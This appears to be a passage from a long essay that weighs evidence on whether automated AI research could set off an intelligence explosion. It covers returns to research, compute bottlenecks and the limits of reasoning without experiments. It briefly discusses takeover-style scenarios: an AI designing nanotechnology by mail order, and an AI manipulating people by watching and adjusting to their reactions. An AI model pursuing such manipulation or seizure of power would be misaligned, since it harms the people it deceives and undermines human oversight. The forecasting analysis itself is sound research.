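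The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite a newer estimate of ten times. If the newer estimate is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the 9% they observed would exceed it. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests its researchers find AI much more useful than before, but it also means recent progress took more research effort than the calculation assumes.

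Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of acceleration. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. This is evidence of stronger feedback at one company, but it does not show that the feedback could sustain itself. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without growth in computing power, and Anthropic's was still growing. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment, which came out two weeks before the company first sold shares to the public.

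Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might not last. In July METR listed several ways it could fade, including shortages of data and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, a "growth spurt" in which AI rapidly improves only part of the system. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress then slows unless AI can also improve the other process.

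### When more copies are not enough

The basic equation assumes that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

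An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the project has to wait while people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to be shared among them. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

Tadepalli compares growth in AI efficiency of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold, and gets an r of 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli bases the estimate for capability on METR's time horizon and the lengths of the tasks in METR's test. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

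The capability figure is probably too high. It assumes that METR's test tasks resemble AI research, and that an AI model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Real AI models fail some fairly short tasks, and they have improved less at tasks that require judgement. An error in this figure would matter less than an error in the efficiency figure, because the capability figure is much further above 1. Lowering the efficiency figure by only about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

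Tadepalli then simulated 200,000 cases, choosing the inputs for each at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of cases. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. The 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on a simplified model. The model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and the possibility that AI will become much better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make one more likely.

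The simulations are more useful for showing which measurements matter. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

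The estimates Tadepalli combined range from 9% to more than threefold a year. The lowest includes only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs. Between 2012 and 2023, they improved efficiency about 2.6-fold, out of a total gain of nearly 7,000-fold. Most of the rest depended on scale, so past progress may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

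### Why the estimates differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studying different stages of automation. Naam measures a loop in which people still choose the problems, check the results and do many of the tasks, as do Cunningham and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden begin after AI has taken over all of this. In Tadepalli's model, AI does a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. The loop could be five times too weak to keep accelerating by itself in 2026 and still become strong enough once people are no longer a bottleneck.

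Estimates based on past data are also more reliable for some stages than for others. Forethought's values of r come from decades in which human researchers improved software, and they may not hold when AI researchers become more numerous and more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues use data from recent AI models, but these data mostly cover AI helping people, not replacing them. Their threshold would be easier to reach if the last few human tasks were delaying everything else, because automating those tasks would then produce an unusually large gain.

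Even fully automated AI research would not necessarily keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates of the trade-off between running a better model and running more copies of a weaker one. These imply that a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If AI labour were the only input to research, that would meet or exceed the 15% threshold. If AI labour had a one-third share and compute for experiments had the rest, one point would add only about 5% to 10% to research output, and progress would slow down. AI companies have published almost no data on how much of their research spending goes on running AI researchers, so outsiders cannot yet tell which case is closer to the truth.

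## Would limited computing power hold it back?

A shortage of chips would almost certainly slow an intelligence explosion driven by software, but nobody knows whether it would prevent one. The main attempt to measure how well researchers can make up for missing compute produced opposite results from the same data. Past progress in AI software also seems to have depended heavily on ever larger training runs. Developers might find ways around this dependence, but most proposed workarounds are untested.

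### Why more researchers need more chips

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they have to train one model with it and one without, then compare the two. Small tests can also mislead. In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

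AI companies use most of their research compute for such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. The split seems similar at Chinese companies.

Automated researchers would produce far more ideas to test on the same chips. Chan and colleagues' central estimate was that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. In January 2026 the world had AI chips equal to a little over 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even if OpenAI had owned all of them, each researcher would have had the equivalent of less than one H100 for experiments. Running the AI researchers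 also takes chips, so a company that adds researchers without buying more chips has fewer left for testing their ideas.

### Substitutes or complements?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like lorries and drivers. Researchers can substitute for compute to some extent by choosing experiments more carefully or making them smaller. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The formula from earlier, in which research output is labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3), has an elasticity of exactly 1.

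The table shows what happens when a company gets much more research labour but no more compute. It assumes compute starts with a two-thirds share, as in that formula.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 3.2 times | About 170 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
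| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

The elasticity also changes what progress needs to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and compute are substitutes, the returns to research, r, need only exceed 1, as before. At an elasticity of exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share, or 3 if the share is one-third. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If labour and compute are complements, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. That is implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

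### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived these conditions and tried to estimate the elasticity from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip rental prices for 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company that responds to a 10% change in relative prices by using more than 10% extra compute per employee is treating compute and researchers as substitutes, while a smaller increase means it is treating them as complements.

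Whitfill and Wu first used raw compute as the input to research. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Because those models kept growing, these experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. If the price of compute halves while training runs grow tenfold, for example, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Yet companies kept shifting spending from staff to compute, as they would if staff could not replace the experiments. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless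 without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not say which answer is right. The first answer relies on somewhat better data. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

Both estimates also have a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimates would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable, because a fixed ratio means that the number of full-size experiments never changes. The first is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the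 side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu used another method.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could also limit progress because some better algorithms help only in large training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements from the period and measured how much compute each improvement saved (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

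Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as training runs got larger. If the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could account for.

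Much of what looked like a stream of new discoveries may therefore have come from using two discoveries at ever larger scale. This also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of similar Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over a plainer Transformer stays at twofold.

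But the experiments were very small. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their trends across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, so small errors in the slope make a large difference. An earlier version of the paper put the total at nearly 7,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in training data or anything developed after 2023, such as reasoning models. Ho thinks better data explains a large part of recent progress, partly because models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute.

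Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme rule to show what dependence on scale could do to an intelligence explosion:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. The last column of the table shows the usual assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability under the extreme rule | Capability if C = A × T |
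|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further has no effect. Under this rule, automated researchers might invent far better algorithms in weeks, but their company could not benefit until it had more chips.

### Ways around the limit

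One possible way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. If results from training runs a thousandth of the full size were reliable, the same chips could test a thousand times as many ideas. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs, and that further research could improve them. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to predict large runs from small ones raises the limit only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at such predictions for progress to keep accelerating.

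Experiments on small models can mislead researchers about large ones. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out the best balance between model size and data for large models. They recommended too little data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models tested. The correction, two years later, was one of the two large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

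Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for training. If a company needs only a third as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run three times as many experiments on such models. Companies have usually used the freed compute to train more ambitious models. In a software intelligence explosion, though, the stock of chips would be fixed, so training runs would stop growing and full-size experiments would stop requiring more compute. That would remove one cause of Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result, but a much larger research workforce would still have to share the same number of full-size experiments.

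Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount, though university laboratories with few chips sometimes do. AI researchers with no prospect of more chips would look for those methods. This is a plausible reply to Gundlach and colleagues, because past discoveries depended partly on what people were looking for. It is still a guess, since nobody knows how many such methods exist.

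AI researchers can also think harder about each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Claude Opus 5.0 by making it keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Across four settings, the model got more out of the same experimental compute when it thought more. But thinking also uses chips, and the most intensive setting cost 42% more in total than using the newer Opus 5.5.

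Today's AI research agents may not be good enough for extra compute to help them much. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for the agent's papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experimental design was holding the agent back, so compute would become the main constraint only once such agents had better judgement.

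Ho expects the compute bottleneck to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion. He argues that if large improvements on fixed compute were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. He gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve 100,000-fold in a year after automation. But the newer estimate of software progress mentioned earlier, tenfold a year instead of threefold, is also his, and it would raise estimates of r several-fold, which would make an explosion more likely.

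### How fast is the supply growing?

In reality, the stock of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but had grown by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match it.

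This growth is very fast by the standards of most industries but slow compared with an intelligence explosion. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock grows by about half in four months, while automation might multiply research labour by hundreds or thousands. Under the toy rule, a company that had reached the limit at T = 10 would need ten times the compute to make full use of algorithms at A = 100. Acquiring that much would take about two years if its stock of chips grew as fast as the world's.

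Supply also depends on power, memory and permission to build. The Decoder reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity in one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which was scarce in 2026. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of that year, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

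So far these obstacles have not stopped the growth. Epoch AI estimates that Google's partner Broadcom shipped Google AI chips with the computing power of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter. That is more than an eighth of the AI computing power the whole world owned in January. Epoch AI also saw signs that growth in total sales was slowing further, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in volume.

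### When revenue buys more chips

If compute limits a software explosion, AI progress could still accelerate, though more slowly, as revenue from better AI buys more chips, which help produce still better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

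In a similar model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, either would fade without the other, but together they would total 1.1.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite in the model within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. Six years would be extraordinarily quick for an economy, but it is far too slow for foom. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also considers the slower feedback loops more reliable. It gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration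 alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments.

The economic loop has already begun in a weak form, since AI companies spend some of their revenue on chips, but they still depend largely on outside investors, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Investors who expect an explosion can pay for chips years before the revenue arrives, which speeds up the loop. If they lose confidence, the supply of new chips could slow even while the technology is improving. Spending on AI also cannot grow faster than the economy for ever.

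### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies measure the trade-off directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would avoid the main problem with Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, staff numbers and model sizes changed together. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

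The survey would probably not distinguish the possibilities well. On the assumptions in the first table, doubling labour alone raises research output by 30% if the elasticity is 2.58, by 26% if it is 1 and by 20% if it is 0.5. Few managers could estimate the effect that precisely. The differences are much larger with ten times the labour, which raises output to 3.2, 2.2 and 1.4 times its original level respectively. AI labour would make such a test practical, because a company can run ten times as many agents for a week far more easily than it can hire ten times as many people.

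Other experiments could test whether software improvements depend on scale. Ho suggests repeating work like that of Gundlach and colleagues with much larger training runs, and extending it to cover better data and the training that follows a model's main run. Only organisations with very large stocks of chips could do this at the scale of the leading models, and they would have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

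## How far can thinking replace experiments?

An AI that reasoned far better than people could learn more from existing data and need fewer experiments, but it would still need some. In mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, AI solved problems in 2026 that people had failed to solve for decades. In biology and chemistry, people still have to test ideas in the laboratory, and AI is producing ideas faster than many laboratories can test them. AI research is closer to mathematics, because its experiments run on computers. The omnipotence claim depends much more on fields that need slower, physical experiments, because it requires an AI to design working machines almost entirely by thought.

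### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made the best-known case against relying on thought alone in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He imagines that an AI more intelligent than any human appears in February 2045, and predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. He is answering people who expected something like Yudkowsky's mail-order route to nanotechnology, completed within days. Kelly thinks they confuse intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

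Kelly argues that some facts are missing from the existing data. Reading every published paper wouldn't reveal how cells age if the papers lack the necessary measurements, and physicists without a particle collider would learn nothing new about particles even if they were a thousand times cleverer. Collecting the missing data takes time because experiments on cells can't run faster than the cells grow. A computer could simulate a cell very fast, but researchers would still have to test the simulation against real cells. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and rejects only the idea that results would be instant.

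He underestimates how much people have missed in the data they already have. One of the steps he quotes as fanciful is an AI solving the protein-folding problem in a few hours. AlphaFold 2 later solved much of that problem by learning from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. This saved a large number of experiments, but it depended on an unusually big and clean collection of results from earlier ones, and most questions in biology have no comparable data.

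### How much data does a better reasoner need?

Yudkowsky argues in *That Alien Message* that a much better reasoner would need much less data. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations, only one is right, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. A perfect reasoner would design each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predicted a yes. It would need only ten experiments, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

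That is a fiftyfold reduction, and with a million explanations it would be 25,000-fold. But no amount of intelligence would reliably bring the number of experiments below ten in the first case or 20 in the second. A reasoner can do better only if it already knows enough to rule out some explanations, or if it has an instrument that gives more than a yes or a no. For instance, a machine that reads a whole genome provides far more information than a test for one gene. Real experiments are also noisy, and no practical experiment may exist that divides the explanations in half.

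Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible in fundamental physics, where a few short equations explain a great deal and a preference for simple theories rules out most candidates. That preference helps little in predicting which of the body's thousands of proteins a new drug will affect, because living things are the product of billions of years of evolutionary accidents.

### Chaos

Some things would remain unpredictable even for a reasoner that knew all the relevant laws. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and the forces acting on it, so that "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that no such intelligence could exist. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast fails once the errors become as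 large as the thing it is meant to predict:

length of forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely reduces the starting error by a factor of about 2¹⁰, so the error takes ten doublings, or 20 days, to reach its old starting size. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster. According to Heninger and Johnson, detailed simulations currently become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on past weather at the same place does better.

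AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* finds that uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom becomes as large as the disks. A launcher a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about four bounces, and quantum uncertainty makes such a launcher impossible.

These limits rule out omniscience, but an AI could still be far better than people at most things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning, yet people make plans that work in a chaotic world. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful patterns. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would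 choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events.

People can also control some systems that nobody can predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. A good pinball player catches the ball with a flipper and aims again instead of calculating 12 bounces ahead. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate, but an AI that might not know how someone would react next month could still watch each reaction and adjust. However, control requires some way to act on the system while it is moving, and nobody has one for the atmosphere.

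AI has improved weather forecasts without removing this limit. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The extra day is valuable to people deciding whether to evacuate. If errors double every two days, gaining a day is equivalent to reducing the starting error by about 30%.

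### Problems too hard to compute

A similar argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they get larger. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. If each extra city doubled the work, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes the argument critics base on such problems. They argue that most tasks that matter are this hard, so even the best AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can. The rewards would be only slightly greater and would add up to little in the long run, so they conclude that superhuman AI would not change the world much.

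Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument. The proofs that these problems are hard mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI can also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would be expected to score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would therefore win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

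Ramez Naam applied the complexity argument to self-improvement in an earlier essay that Gwern quotes. In his example, if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as the team that built it could design only a mind 1.4 times as capable as the team, or 70% as capable as the AI itself. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself and get 100%, which refutes the example. Each real improvement might still take more work than the last, and the returns to research, r, are meant to measure whether it does.

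Other mathematical limits have similar loopholes. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* notes that an AI improving itself would not need to do this. It could answer "don't know" about a design it could not analyse, and try another.

Gwern's reply is strongest where a nearly right answer is nearly as good as the right one. A delivery route that is 0.05% too long uses a little extra fuel, but a decryption key with one wrong digit is useless. Chemistry is in between. Chemists cannot calculate the exact behaviour of a large molecule, so they use approximations. A small error can change the prediction of whether a drug will stick to its target, so they have to make the drug and test it. Complexity seldom makes a practical problem hopeless for an AI, but it does make some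 experiments necessary. Gwern accepts that complexity shows "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent".

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who previously worked in biology and neuroscience, tried to find a position between Kelly's and Yudkowsky's in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks they would neither transform the world within days nor make little difference. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same, and lists five things that could keep those returns low.

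| Limit | Amodei's example | How an AI might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments must follow one another | Invent laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists have many theories about particles but too little data to choose between them | Help to build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
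| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another very far ahead | Little for prediction, though better tools can give more control over living cells |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits | Improve the trial system or make some trials unnecessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

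Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first and less as AI finds ways around them. For biology, he estimates that AI could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, and so achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than waiting for results. Many don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

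He also argues that people could have made many of them years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. He writes that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how they could use it. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because some of the delay was laboratory work. Biologists found the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but experiments didn't show that they formed part of an immune system until 2007. Looking back at successes also leaves out the many neglected ideas that would have led nowhere.

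Some commenters on Amodei's essay thought his estimate was far too low and objected that he gives no reason for AI to stop at roughly the level of the best humans. One argued that nobody can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could think about it more than all of civilisation has thought about any topic. Another accepted that many experiments would have to be done in sequence, but still expected AI to develop nanotechnology fairly quickly, if it is physically possible, and then use it to experiment much faster. For that to happen, AI would have to develop nanotechnology before it had the faster experiments that nanotechnology would make possible.

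### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law, which earlier described how human attention limits AI research, also applies to physical experiments. If physical steps take a share p of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/s)

Suppose a project spends 40% of its time waiting for physical steps and 60% on thinking. Thinking 100 times faster would shorten that 60% to 0.6%, so the project would take 40.6% as long as before, which is about 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make the project more than 2.5 times faster. Better thinking could do more if it also reduced the number of physical steps.

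| Share of time spent on physical steps | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | With half as many physical steps as well | With a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 times | 17 times | 53 times |
| 40% | 2.5 times | 4.9 times | 22 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 12 times |

The quality of an AI's thinking therefore matters more than its speed in any field that depends on experiments. An AI that needed a tenth as many experiments as a good scientist could transform the field, but one that only thought a hundred times faster would soon be waiting for experimental results.

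Running more projects at once can also raise a field's output without speeding up any single project. This is partly why Amodei can expect tenfold progress in biology even though cells will grow no faster. The extra projects would require more laboratory equipment and more people or robots to operate it.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) provides a rough check on these figures. The company analysed 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and surveyed 528 scientists. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. In Anthropic's economic model, these fields would produce three to four times as much research on the same budget if AI did all the non-physical work, while mostly computational fields would produce 15 to 16 times as much.

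Those estimates are for a field's total output, so they can exceed the 2.5-fold limit on a single project. They also assume far better AI than exists now. Radar Digital reports that if scientists widely adopted current AI, the same model predicts about twice as much research in computing and statistics and 1.4 times as much in chemistry. The model takes little account of equipment and material costs, which would probably lower the figures for laboratory science further.

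### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics shows what AI can do when it needs nothing from the outside world. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. An AI can try an argument, find the mistake and try again thousands of times in a day, and proof-checking software can confirm the result.

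Thought alone still fails on most hard problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Its model had attempted about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. A success rate of around 9% is extraordinary by human standards, but far from the ability to solve any problem by thinking.

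Hall reported in September 2026, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI had sped up drug discovery and experimental biology far less than mathematics. The best evidence on why is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, described in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

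A growing backlog is what Amdahl's law predicts when AI speeds up only some of the steps. But it does not show that experiments have become slower, or that the untested ideas are any good. Codreanu says in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the study did not examine the ideas' quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. The survey may also overestimate how much scientists use AI because, as Hall notes, the researchers recruited people through online panels.

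Checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Hall reports that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking gains a little over five. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check what it does. Gamble observes that in physical fields, checking the model's answer means doing the experiment.

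Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading and writing will not speed up a project much if it is waiting for a cell culture to grow.

Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that so far they can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can design a more informative next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match.

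Protein design shows how large that saving can be. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. A laboratory would therefore test three to five designs for each success, instead of seven to ten. This saves money and materials but not necessarily much time, because a laboratory can test ten designs side by side almost as quickly as three.

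The mail-order story requires much more than this. Suppose a tiny machine is made of ten new proteins, each with a 30% chance of working as designed. The chance that all ten work the first time is about one in 170,000. To raise that to 90%, the AI would have to be right about each protein 99% of the time, and the proteins would also have to fit together. A laboratory that could test the parts separately would need only about 30 or 40 tests to find a working version of each. Because a few rounds of experiments can replace such a large improvement in reasoning, even a very intelligent AI would probably choose to run them. But each round would add days or weeks to a plan that was supposed to take about one week.

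### Drugs in clinical trials

New medicines have to pass clinical trials, which are among the slowest experiments. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, examined drugs from companies that specialise in using AI. Between 80% and 90% had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the usual industry rate. In phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients, about 40% had succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though few of the drugs had got that far.

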